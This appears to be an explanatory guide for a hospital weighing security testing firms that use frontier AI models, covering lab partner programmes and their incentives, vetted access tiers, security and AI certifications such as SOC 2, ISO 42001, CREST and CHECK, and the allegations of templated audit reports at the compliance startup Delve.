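OpenAI's page about the network is more useful than a partner badge because it links each named firm to a particular use. Sophos uses the models in its Managed Risk service to verify whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Cisco "is validating" Daybreak Blue and Red in its scanners, which suggests that it is still trying them out. Cisco's entry is the only one that names the access tiers. A client buying a different service from one of these firms can't assume that the service uses the models.

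A partner's use of a lab's models can change within months. When Darktrace joined OpenAI's partner program in June, it planned to "evaluate ways" to include the models in its products, according to Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program*. OpenAI now describes Darktrace as using its models to add business context to security incidents. A client that found only the original announcement would underestimate Darktrace's use of the models, and would overestimate a firm's use if that firm had since dropped its plans.

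### When a partner recommends the lab's model

Suppose the firm finishes its test and advises the hospital to rebuild the appointment chatbot on Claude. This may be good advice, but the firm could also gain from it. If the firm deployed the new chatbot, the hospital would count towards the firm's next partner level, and would count again under customer stories if it agreed to appear in one.

The firm might also earn money from the partnership. Anthropic gives partners referral credit for new business, along with deal protection, which in software sales usually means the firm that registered a prospective customer keeps the credit for the sale. Channel Dive reported that the partner portal tracks commissions. *Services Partner Special. The CPN Services Program, end to end* (Anthropic, 2026) also lists a "Frontier incentive" and credits for trying out Claude as benefits. OpenAI's partners have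 similar reasons to favour OpenAI. It has set aside $150 million for its network, and Kapase said in CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know* that this would pay for expenses such as training, marketing and part of the cost of delivering services.

Under Anthropic's *Referral Partner Program Terms and Conditions*, a partner introduced a client to Anthropic's sales staff and arranged a meeting with an executive who controlled the relevant budget. If the client signed a contract within six months, Anthropic paid the partner a fee based on the first order. The terms did not require the partner to tell the client about the fee. They predate the partner network, which may have replaced them.

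Government clients have more protection. Anthropic requires a partner that accepts benefits for a government project to disclose them to the client in writing before using them. If the benefit is funding, the client must also gain financially, for example through free or discounted services. Government bodies under the agreement include any enterprise that a government controls or in which it holds at least 30 percent, so a county hospital would probably be covered. The agreement has no such disclosure rule for private clients.

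A private hospital can ask for the same disclosure in its contract. It should ask whether the firm, or any company in its group, receives money, credits, discounts or progress towards a partner level if the hospital buys a lab's products, and whether it has similar arrangements with other labs. Such arrangements are no reason to reject the firm as a tester, but the hospital would be wise to get advice on which model to choose from someone who doesn't gain from the choice. The same conflict arises if the firm assesses a chatbot that already runs on Claude, because a harsh report could embarrass a company that gives the firm business.

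The hospital may also get a sales call from Anthropic. Partners need any appropriate consent from a client before passing on its contact details for this purpose, and the hospital can refuse.

### Reading a firm's announcement

Some security firms announce that they have joined Anthropic's verification programme, which is separate from the partner network. Such an announcement is more relevant to a penetration test than a partner level is, but the client has to check it against the programme's rules. The partner agreement's rule on press releases concerns membership of the network, so it gives the client no reason to think that Anthropic approved the wording of an announcement about the verification programme.

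Mondoo sells a service that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. Its co-founder Münch writes in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* that the company's research team now has verified access to Claude's dual-use capabilities. If so, Anthropic has approved at least one of Mondoo's accounts. Münch doesn't name a tier. He describes a programme for Opus models, which suggests he wrote before Anthropic introduced the tiers and added Mythos in October. Anthropic is moving earlier members to "the relevant new program tier", and a client would have to ask Mondoo which tier that is.

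Münch says the access is for "our internal research team" and that customers don't deal with the model behind it, which matches what Anthropic calls internal use. Münch doesn't claim that Mondoo may run Claude with relaxed safeguards on a customer's systems, and clients shouldn't infer this from the announcement. The announcement also mentions a 60 percent reduction in open vulnerabilities, but presents it as something Mondoo had already achieved, so it isn't evidence of what the new access adds.

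Münch overstates Anthropic's clearance by calling it "an independent read on how a company actually operates". Anthropic reviews who is applying and what they want to do, but it relies partly on the applicant's own statements and doesn't list any inspection of the applicant's work for customers. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* also calls the vetting "an independent read on how we operate", but this doesn't strengthen the evidence, since both firms are describing themselves.

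Secure.com and Cycode both say they have access to Claude's "full" dual-use capabilities. In a September approval email that its recipient posted online, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic lifted the default blocks on work such as "basic pentesting", but only for one account and for the uses described in the application. It kept the block on command-and-control infrastructure, the servers from which an attacker directs hacked machines. Red teams often build such servers to imitate an attacker, so a client could easily expect more from the word "full" than the firm can deliver.

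An email like this isn't enough proof on its own if the hospital's firm offers one, because it identifies the approved account by a long code without naming the company and doesn't repeat the uses Anthropic approved.

Cymulate, which simulates attacks so that customers can test their defences, says that it joined the programme to give its research lab access. In its announcement, it devotes a section to how Mythos changes the balance between attackers and defenders, but never says that it can use Mythos. It correctly lists penetration testing among the uses that the programme supports, but under the current rules a firm needs Red Team Access for this work. Cymulate doesn't name its tier or say that Anthropic has approved any work for customers.

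### How much partner status is worth

*Deployment creds mark out Anthropic’s top tier partners*, by the analyst firm HFS Research, calls the numbers behind the Global Premier partner level "procurement-grade evidence" because Anthropic verifies them every quarter and buyers can look them up. This is a fair judgement if the hospital wants a consultancy to introduce Claude to thousands of employees, since a firm with 100 customers in production has done similar work many times. For a penetration test, the published customer stories are probably the most useful evidence, because the hospital can phone the customers and ask whether the firm has tested anything for them.

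Membership also involves some screening. A firm must tell Anthropic about convictions or investigations for bribery, fraud or money laundering, and go through anti-bribery checks. A firm that lies about its partner level also risks losing its logo, exam discounts and referral income. That risk should worry a firm that earns much of its money from Claude more than one that joined last month. But the screening mostly concerns legal risks to Anthropic and doesn't measure a tester's skill. Anthropic also profits when partners sell its models, so it has less reason than a client to drop a firm that tests badly but brings in sales.

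The hospital shouldn't mark a firm down for not being a partner. A six-person testing company can't commit to having ten certified employees, however good its testers are. A firm may also be missing from the verification programme for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### How to check the claim

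The hospital can look up whether a firm is a lab's commercial partner, though not whether the firm is approved to use restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network* page links to a directory of services partners, and OpenAI has a "Find a partner" search. The hospital should start from the lab's own website instead of following a link from the firm. Anthropic has a separate "Powered by Claude" directory of businesses that use Claude in their products, and a firm that appears only there may not be in the partner network.

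According to Anthropic, the services directory shows every partner's level, certified team, customer deployments and public references. If the firm is missing, it may have joined very recently or be listed under a parent company's name, and the hospital should ask the firm which is true. If the firm is listed, the hospital should check both its level and whether its numbers still meet the thresholds, because the numbers can fall months before the level does.

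The name in the directory should match the company that will sign the contract. Under the Anthropic agreement, a member's sister companies may take part, but Anthropic can remove one of them and keep the rest. A firm that changes owner must tell Anthropic within 30 days, and Anthropic may then end the firm's membership. If the firm has recently been sold, the hospital should ask whether it is still a member.

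The hospital should save a dated copy of the directory entry when it signs. If it signs in December 2026, it should check the entry again in January, after the year-end review and the next round of promotions. If the partnership was one of its reasons for choosing the firm, it can name the programme, the level and the member company in the contract and require the firm to report any change.

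## Which certificates and accreditations bear on the work?

The hospital's 40-person firm also claims SOC 2 and ISO certificates. How much the hospital can learn from them depends on what the auditor examined. Some credentials cover how a company protects information, while others cover its penetration tests, the skill of one employee or the behaviour of an AI product.

In nearly all of these schemes, the firm pays its own assessor. This is normal in auditing and doesn't make the results worthless. But the firm often also chooses which parts of its business the assessor looks at, and it may have left out the part the hospital wants to hire.

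### SOC 2

Accountants write SOC 2 reports under rules set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the company being audited decides whether to add confidentiality, privacy, availability or the accuracy of its data processing. The hospital should look for a report that covers confidentiality, since the testers will hold a list of the hospital's unfixed security flaws.

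For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Suppose the firm's rule is to close a tester's accounts on the day the tester leaves. A Type I auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense. A Type II auditor also checks when accounts were closed for a sample of people who left during the period. Type II is therefore much better evidence, and it is the only type that Anthropic lists as proof of an in-house red team's security programme.

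SOC 2 has no public register. Firms usually share the report under a confidentiality agreement. The hospital should ask for the full report, because a website badge doesn't show the type, the dates or the services covered. Auditors also vary in how carefully they work. The AICPA now tells the reviewers who check accounting firms to look for SOC 2 reports that are identical from one client to the next, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

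The auditor examines only the system the firm describes in the report. If the firm described its customer portal and left out its testers' laptops, a clean report is no evidence about the laptops. The auditor also doesn't judge whether the testers are good at finding flaws.

### ISO/IEC 27001

A certifier, usually a private company, issues an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate after checking that the firm identifies its security risks, decides what to do about them and acts on those decisions. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year to check a sample of the firm's work.

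The hospital should ask for the firm's certificate and its Statement of Applicability. The certificate states the scope, meaning the activities and places that the certifier audited. The Statement of Applicability lists the security controls the firm has chosen and its reasons for leaving any out. A firm doesn't have to adopt all 93 controls in the standard's annex, so two certified firms can protect data quite differently.

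The hospital can look the certificate up in the certifier's own records, such as Schellman's *Certificate Directory*, or in CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates. It should also look up the certifier. Anyone can issue a certificate, so national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certifiers are competent and publish what each one may certify. For example, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman lists ISO/IEC 27001:2013 and an office in Tampa. Certificates under that edition of the standard expired in October 2025, so a current certificate should name its replacement, ISO/IEC 27001:2022.

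A firm can manage information security well and still write poor test reports. The certifier doesn't assess the reports.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Companies that use AI can be certified as well as those that build it, so a testing firm that only uses Claude is eligible. NIST has matched the standard against its own AI risk framework, and the headings it lists include AI policy, AI risk assessment, objectives for responsible use, and suppliers. An auditor might ask the hospital's firm how it handles the risk of a model reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, and who is responsible for catching the mistake. The auditor would not repeat the model's work to see how often it reports such flaws.

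The certificate is still uncommon in some fields. BSI, a large certifier, certified a British defence company only in May (*Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). The hospital shouldn't penalise a small testing firm for not having one yet.

Someone also has to check that the auditors understand AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to 42001, on top of the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives its release date as 7 July 2025. Accreditation bodies have begun to use it. India's NABCB, for example, has added the 42006 requirements to the form it uses to review certifiers' paperwork, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

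Some certifiers were accredited for 42001 before 42006 existed, so an older certificate isn't necessarily bad. The hospital can ask whether an accreditation body has since assessed the certifier against 42006. It should also check that the accreditation covers 42001 at all, because a certifier accredited for 27001 needs separate accreditation for AI.

### CREST

CREST, an international nonprofit, accredits companies that sell security services. According to its *Discipline requirements*, CREST reviews a company's staff vetting, use of contractors, contracts and complaint handling. For penetration testing, it also reviews how the company prepares, scopes and carries out tests, and how it stores the client's information. These checks are closer to what the hospital is buying than anything in an ISO audit.

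A company applies for CREST accreditation separately for each discipline. If CREST has accredited the hospital's firm only for incident response, it has not assessed the firm's penetration tests. CREST's online directory lists accredited companies and their services. The hospital can ask the firm when CREST last assessed it.

A CREST-accredited firm doesn't necessarily employ CREST-qualified testers. *Our Accreditation Standards* says that CREST assesses a firm's staff on their skills, experience or any qualifications they hold, so the hospital has to check the individual testers separately.

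A firm may also mention CREST on its website without holding full accreditation. It may be at the Pathway or Pathway+ stage. Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* describes both stages as steps towards full accreditation. Or the firm may have signed the AI Charter, which CREST describes as "a voluntary commitment". More than 100 organisations have signed it, and signing involves no assessment of the firm's work.

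### CREST's rules for testing with AI

On 28 July 2026, CREST added two sets of AI requirements to its standards, according to its announcement (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7 covers responsible AI use across a whole company, and Annex B covers AI in penetration tests. CREST's own research had found that 69 percent of penetration testing providers already used AI, and that 85 percent expected clients to demand more openness about it.

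The most detailed public account comes from Denis Kucinic, an executive at the Canadian testing firm Packetlabs, which has the new accreditation and so has a reason to praise it. According to Kucinic, in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, Domain 7 applies whenever AI touches client information, even if a model only summarises a log. The firm must have a policy on AI, restrict unauthorised tools and make sure its staff understand what AI does badly. Annex B has six parts:

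- where AI fits into the firm's testing method;
- how the firm keeps AI-assisted work within the authorised scope;
- how it protects client data, including where a model processes it;
- how it controls attack content that a model generates;
- how qualified testers confirm each finding and decide how serious it is;
- how an expert reviews reports and repair advice before the client gets them.

Annex B excludes fully autonomous attacks, so this accreditation is not evidence that CREST has assessed a firm's service if AI agents attack a portal overnight unsupervised.

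Annex B is optional, but Kucinic describes Domain 7 as part of the baseline, and Simpson places it among the requirements for all service providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* called the requirements for AI-enabled testing an optional add-on, which fits Annex B but not these accounts of Domain 7. A firm that CREST accredited before July got its accreditation without either. The hospital should therefore ask whether CREST has assessed the firm against Domain 7 yet, and whether the firm has applied for Annex B.

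More than 50 members had begun the process by the launch. In September CREST accredited the first ten for AI-enabled testing, including Packetlabs, ImmuniWeb and JUMPSEC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. So if the hospital insisted on this accreditation now, it would rule out most good testers. It can instead ask the firm to explain how it meets each part of Annex B of the standard, which CREST emails to anyone who fills in a short form.

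A firm that tests the chatbot needs a different accreditation, Security Testing of AI, which CREST launched in August for firms that attack their clients' AI systems. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), CREST assesses the firm's expertise, methods and tools, and expects tests to cover the whole system around a model, including its data sources and the other software it can operate. A firm must already have CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together.

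CREST also plans AI requirements for other services, including security operations and incident response. Until it introduces them, a firm that uses a model to monitor the hospital's network can offer a Domain 7 assessment but no CREST accreditation for that use of AI.

### CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO

CHECK is a penetration testing scheme run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC designed it for central government, public bodies and critical national infrastructure, according to its *CHECK penetration testing*. The NCSC also publishes a list of member companies.

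CHECK is unusually strong evidence because the NCSC looks at actual test reports. It assesses companies when they join and then samples their work at random throughout the year. For this sampling, companies must send it their reports on all systems below the SECRET classification. A British public hospital that buys a CHECK test can expect its own report to go to the NCSC.

The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) states that the NCSC makes only a basic check of a company's finances, and that membership doesn't guarantee that hiring the company is free of security risk. It also states that the NCSC hasn't assessed any member's ability to analyse specialist technology such as embedded systems. A hospital that wants its infusion pumps tested therefore needs other evidence of that skill.

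Not every job a member firm does is a CHECK test. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), a CHECK team consists only of registered testers, and its report must show the scheme's logo and name the team leader responsible. If the hospital wants a CHECK test, it should ask for one in the contract.

The November 2024 version of this standard has no rules on AI-assisted testing. It mentions a language model only in footnotes, which credit one with helping to write the definitions. But several of its general rules affect AI anyway:

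- The company must describe its tools at the planning meeting, so that the client understands they are safe and come from trusted sources. It must discuss any further tools before using them.
- No sensitive client data may leave the client's network unless it will form part of the report. A tester who pastes a hospital's configuration files into a model on a lab's servers could easily break this rule.
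- Heavy reliance on automated scanners without enough interpretation falls short of the standard. The NCSC wrote this about tools such as port scanners, but a client could reasonably apply it to unchecked output from a model.

The NCSC reviews the standard every autumn and publishes changes by the following February, so a client should check for a newer version. The NCSC has also given general advice on AI, which doesn't bind CHECK companies as a scheme rule would. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reported that the NCSC told organisations to consider the legal and operational risks before using AI to look for flaws. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reported that in August it issued interim advice on AI agents, which recommends human oversight and a way to stop an agent at once.

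A FedRAMP 3PAO is a firm accredited to assess cloud services that want to sell to US government agencies. The accreditation covers the firm's independence and its competence to do these assessments, which include penetration tests. FedRAMP lists recognised assessors in its online marketplace. A 3PAO should know how to test a cloud service against a long list of government requirements, but its status is no evidence of how it uses AI for a private hospital. The hospital should also check that "FedRAMP" on a firm's website means the firm is an assessor, because some firms may mean only that they store data with a cloud company that has passed a FedRAMP assessment.

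### Certificates held by individual testers

Accreditation of a company can't tell the hospital who will do the work. For that it can ask about the testers' own certificates:

- OSCP, from the training company OffSec, requires a candidate to break into a practice network in just under 24 hours and then write a report. The original certificate never expires. A newer version, OSCP+, lapses after three years.
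- GPEN, from the certification body GIAC, involves a supervised exam on penetration testing methods. Holders have to renew it every four years.
- CREST Registered Tester is CREST's exam for working testers. It can count towards membership of a CHECK team.

GIAC has a public directory of certificate holders. The hospital can check an OSCP by asking the tester for the link to the digital certificate on the issuer's site, and the CREST certificate by asking CREST.

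CREST warns that a pass in its exams "merely demonstrates technical competence" and doesn't replace the other requirements for CHECK. A CHECK tester also needs government security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. Team members had until March 2026 to get the title, according to *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025).

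Individual testers hold these certificates, which don't cover how the firm stores data. They are also weak evidence that a tester can supervise an AI model. Someone who earned the OSCP in 2019 still holds it, but earned it when no firm had a frontier model to use for break-ins. The hospital could ask that tester to describe a flaw that a model recently reported wrongly and explain how they noticed the error.

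### STAR for AI and AIUC-1

Two newer schemes deal directly with AI. One is STAR for AI, run by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry nonprofit that publishes the results in a free online registry.

At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its AI security. It can also run its answers through a scoring tool called Valid-AI-ted to earn a badge. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that neither option involves a third-party audit. The badge shows that a program has graded the company's own answers, but a client could easily mistake it for an outside check. The CSA introduced the tool for cloud services in 2025, and members could use it for free and submit as often as they liked, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025). If the same terms apply to the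 AI questionnaire, a company can keep rewriting its answers until they pass.

Level 2 adds an outside audit, but the CSA has changed which audits it accepts. When the level launched on 20 November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The CSA's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now also lists routes through ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, each with a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted. A company can therefore reach Level 2 without an outside auditor examining how it manages AI. The hospital should look up which route the firm took.

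Few companies took part at first. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (May 2026) named Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk as having submitted entries. It listed only Microsoft and Zendesk at Level 2. None of the four is mainly a penetration testing firm. Anthropic's entry covers its own services, so a testing firm can't claim it just because it uses Claude.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Its auditors test a product's guardrails, the limits meant to stop an agent from doing harm. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, contrasts this testing with ISO/IEC 42001's focus on risk management, though it sells audits for both. Sensiba, which has provisional approval as an auditor, names five others: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. The company that wants the certificate hires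 the auditor.

AIUC-1 would be useful to a hospital that is buying an agent, or to a firm that relies on one. Certification is still rare; Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that it was the first in its category to be certified. The hospital should ask when the AIUC-1 auditor last tested the agent and whether the agent's maker has changed the underlying model since.

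### When a valid certificate covers something else

A real, current certificate can still be irrelevant, probably most often because it belongs to another legal entity. Suppose the hospital signs a contract with a small testing company that a larger software group bought last year. The group has a SOC 2 report and displays the SOC 2 logo on every subsidiary's website. But the auditor examined only the parent company's systems, and the testers still use their old laptops and file storage. The hospital can catch this by comparing the name in the report with the name in the contract and asking whether the report's system description includes the testing company.

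In other cases the certificate covers a different product. Fieldguide's AIUC-1 certificate, for instance, covers its Field Agents, not the whole company or any other agent it may build. Similarly, a security firm might get AIUC-1 for a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions, but that would be no evidence about the agent it uses to attack the hospital's portal.

The certificate may also cover a different period from the work. Suppose the firm has a SOC 2 Type II report for January to June 2026, began using a restricted model in October, and will test the portal in April 2027. The auditor never saw the firm use the model. Some firms offer a "bridge letter" for the months since the audit, stating that their controls haven't changed in any important way. The firm writes this letter itself, so the hospital should treat it as the firm's own statement.

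### Reading a scope statement

An ISO certificate usually fits on one or two pages, and the scope may be a single sentence. Suppose the hospital's firm sends this one, invented here for illustration:

> **Example Security Ltd, 12 Mill Street, Leeds**
> Information security management system for the provision of managed firewall and email security services.
> Statement of Applicability version 4, 3 February 2025.
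> ISO/IEC 27001:2022. Valid until 2 March 2028.

The firm could truthfully advertise itself as "ISO 27001 certified". Its certificate is in date, uses the current edition of the standard and names the same company as the contract, but it covers only firewalls and email security. The penetration testers aren't part of either service, so the certifier had no reason to look at how they use a model or what they put into it.

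A client could also ask about two other details. The only address listed is the Leeds office, so testers who work from home may fall outside the audit even if the firm adds testing to the scope. The Statement of Applicability dates from February 2025, a year before OpenAI announced its first pilot of vetted access, so the firm can't have chosen those controls with its present use of restricted models in mind.

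A firm can have honest reasons for a narrow scope. Firms often start with the service whose customers first asked for a certificate, and a smaller audit costs less. The firm would mislead the hospital only if it presented the certificate as evidence about its testing.

If the scope had read "provision of penetration testing and managed security services", the testing team would be inside it. The hospital shouldn't reject that wording because it doesn't mention AI, since scope statements rarely list tools. It can find out whether the firm has dealt with the model by asking for:

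- the entry in the firm's risk assessment that covers putting client data into the model;
- the record of the firm's checks on the lab, and on any cloud platform in between, as suppliers;
- the date of the certifier's last visit, and whether the certifier looked at the testing team's work.

The firm may want to black out parts of these documents. If they have no entry for the model, the firm probably began using it without updating its security management. In that case, the certificate is poor evidence about how the firm uses the model, even though testing is in scope.

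### Matching the credential to the question

The hospital doesn't need a firm with every credential. It can start from what it wants to know:

| Question | Most useful credential | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm protect client information? | SOC 2 Type II, or ISO/IEC 27001 with testing in scope | The full SOC 2 report; the certifier's directory or CertSearch |
| Does it manage its own use of AI? | ISO/IEC 42001, or a CREST assessment against Domain 7 | The certifier's directory; CREST |
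| Does it run penetration tests properly? | CREST accreditation for penetration testing, or CHECK | CREST's directory; the NCSC's list |
| Do its testers supervise AI during a test? | CREST's AI-enabled testing accreditation | CREST |
| Can it test the chatbot? | CREST's Security Testing of AI | CREST |
| Can this particular tester break into systems? | OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester | The issuer |
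| Has an outsider tested this AI agent? | AIUC-1 | The certificate and the auditor |
| Has the lab approved the model for client work? | None | The lab's approval, as shown by the firm |
| Will AI agents stay within the authorised scope? | None | Controls and logs for the test itself |

Holding any of these credentials doesn't mean a lab has approved the firm. A CREST or CHECK accreditation can support a firm's application for Red Team Access, but Anthropic warns that the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

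CREST's Annex B and AIUC-1 come closest to covering how agents behave. An assessor can check that a firm has a procedure for keeping its agents within scope, or that an agent behaved well in a set of trials. Neither check can establish what the agent will do on the hospital's network, where it may encounter systems and instructions that the trials didn't include.

OWASP has published a more detailed standard for platforms that run penetration tests autonomously. It contains 173 requirements in three tiers. To meet the lowest tier, a platform must stay within scope, stop immediately when told to and keep a record of what it did. But OWASP has no certification body for the standard and doesn't require an outside audit. A vendor can claim the middle tier, called "Verified", after assessing its own product, so the hospital should ask who did the assessment and request the results.

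## How far can a client rely on an audit report?

A client that reads a SOC 2 report trusts that an independent auditor examined the evidence and wrote the conclusions. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that this wasn't true of reports for hundreds of companies that had used Delve, an American startup. Delve sells compliance automation software, which gathers a company's policies and evidence for an auditor. It denies the allegations. A 40-person security firm could easily have used such software to get its own report, so the hospital needs to know what could go wrong and how much of it a careful reader would notice.

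### The leaked reports

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the auditors simply signed them. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of an employee of one of Delve's customers. In December 2025 somebody emailed several hundred customers about a spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, that contained links to draft audit reports. The employee compared notes with people at other customers before publishing.

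The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. Each company is supposed to describe its own systems in one section of its report, but DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software from that section in 493 of the reports. Another stock sentence, which contained a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. This alone would be weak evidence of fraud, because companies often start from a template, but the auditor's sections are harder to explain.

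Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, so each should have contained an auditor's own tests. According to DeepDelver, the tests and conclusions were identical in all 259. Every report stated that the auditor couldn't test the company's response to security incidents because nobody had reported any, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. The reports also stated that none of the companies had lost a customer or made significant changes to key staff.

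DeepDelver concedes that 259 companies might all have gone three months without a breach. It is much less likely that none of them lost a customer. If each company had only a 5 percent chance of losing one in that time, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be 0.95^259, or about one in 600,000.

Some drafts also contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the company had filled in its own description. In others, random letters typed into the spreadsheet appeared where the company's details belonged. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports that some companies had published and found that only the auditor's digital signature differed. If this is right, it undermines the defence that the drafts were only a starting point.

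DeepDelver claims that nearly all of Delve's recent customers used two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001. Delve had described its auditors as based in the United States, but DeepDelver alleges that both firms worked from India and had little more than mailing addresses in America. An audit done from India can be good, so the more serious allegation is that the firms signed conclusions they hadn't reached themselves.

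The post also says that Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. DeepDelver says the employer only ever got an automated scan for known flaws, although the security page that Delve hosted for it listed a penetration test.

DeepDelver isn't a neutral witness. According to DeepDelver, the writer's own employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, sent customers false answers based on them, and kept quiet. But that admission also makes the account more believable, because it embarrasses the employer as well as Delve.

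### Delve's answer and the aftermath

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers in December that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that their reports were valid. After the post appeared in March, the company called it "misleading" and inaccurate, according to AIChief.

By April Delve was blaming an attacker who, Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, had bought its product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. He said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context, and that every compliance platform uses policy templates. But he also apologised, saying Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He promised that Delve would remove some audit firms from its network, stop any automation involved in the audits, and offer every active customer a free new audit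 and penetration test.

Both sides agree that the spreadsheet was real, since Kaushik calls it "our audit tracking spreadsheet", but they disagree about what the drafts prove. Kaushik doesn't explain in the April statement why drafts would contain an auditor's finished conclusions. But the offer of new audits isn't an admission that the old ones were fake, since a company might make that offer to calm its customers.

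The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, had removed it from its directory. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Scape, a Delve customer, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) the day after it learned of the allegations, saying that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, but Scape's clients again had to rely on the company's own statement, which the audit was supposed to make unnecessary.

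The dispute reached a federal court in Texas in April because of a data breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI labs and had never been a Delve customer. Attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, widely used software for connecting to AI models, and Mercor was among the thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve. After the breach, it dropped Delve and announced that it would get certified again through a competitor.

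Two plaintiffs sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve together in *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, a proposed class action. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that their complaint accuses Delve of fabricating at least 494 compliance reports. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, so the lawsuit shouldn't count as an independent source for the allegation. None of the defendants had been found liable when ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a genuine audit would have prevented the breach, since the malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes.

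Another Delve customer, Context AI, had a security incident soon afterwards. Delve had handled the certifications of the startup, which trains AI agents, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. Companies with genuine audits have incidents too, so two cases can't establish that Delve's customers were less secure than others.

None of this is a finding by a court or regulator that Delve or its auditors committed fraud. A client whose supplier used Delve still has good reason to ask for a new report from a different auditor.

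### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an honest auditor has a conflict of interest, because the security firm that wants a clean report chooses the auditor, pays the bill and can hire a different one next year. A client that relies on the report, such as a hospital, has no say in these decisions.

Compliance platforms can make the conflict worse. A platform promises its customers a quick and painless audit, and an auditor who annoys the platform may lose every customer it refers, rather than one customer's fee.

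The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's regulator at 473 of these factories. About half kept the usual system, in which the factory chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once:

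- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from the trial attracting more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

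The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can distort what they report, and that auditing works much better when someone other than the audited company assigns the auditor and checks the results. But the hospital can't infer from it that half of all SOC 2 reports are false. Gujarat's auditors worked in a different market under a different regulator, and an engineer can re-measure a chimney more easily than anyone can re-measure a company's security. The researchers also changed several things together, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors.

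### Do weaker firms want certificates more?

A certificate can mislead clients even if no firm lies to get it. If it is easy to obtain, the firms with the most to gain from it may be those that clients would otherwise distrust, a problem economists call adverse selection.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman tested the idea on websites. He checked which of about half a million popular sites had a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of such seals. He judged the sites' behaviour by ratings from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4 percent of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave.

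Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, however, were slightly more trustworthy than average. BBBOnline was a more selective scheme, so how hard a certificate is to get seems to matter a great deal.

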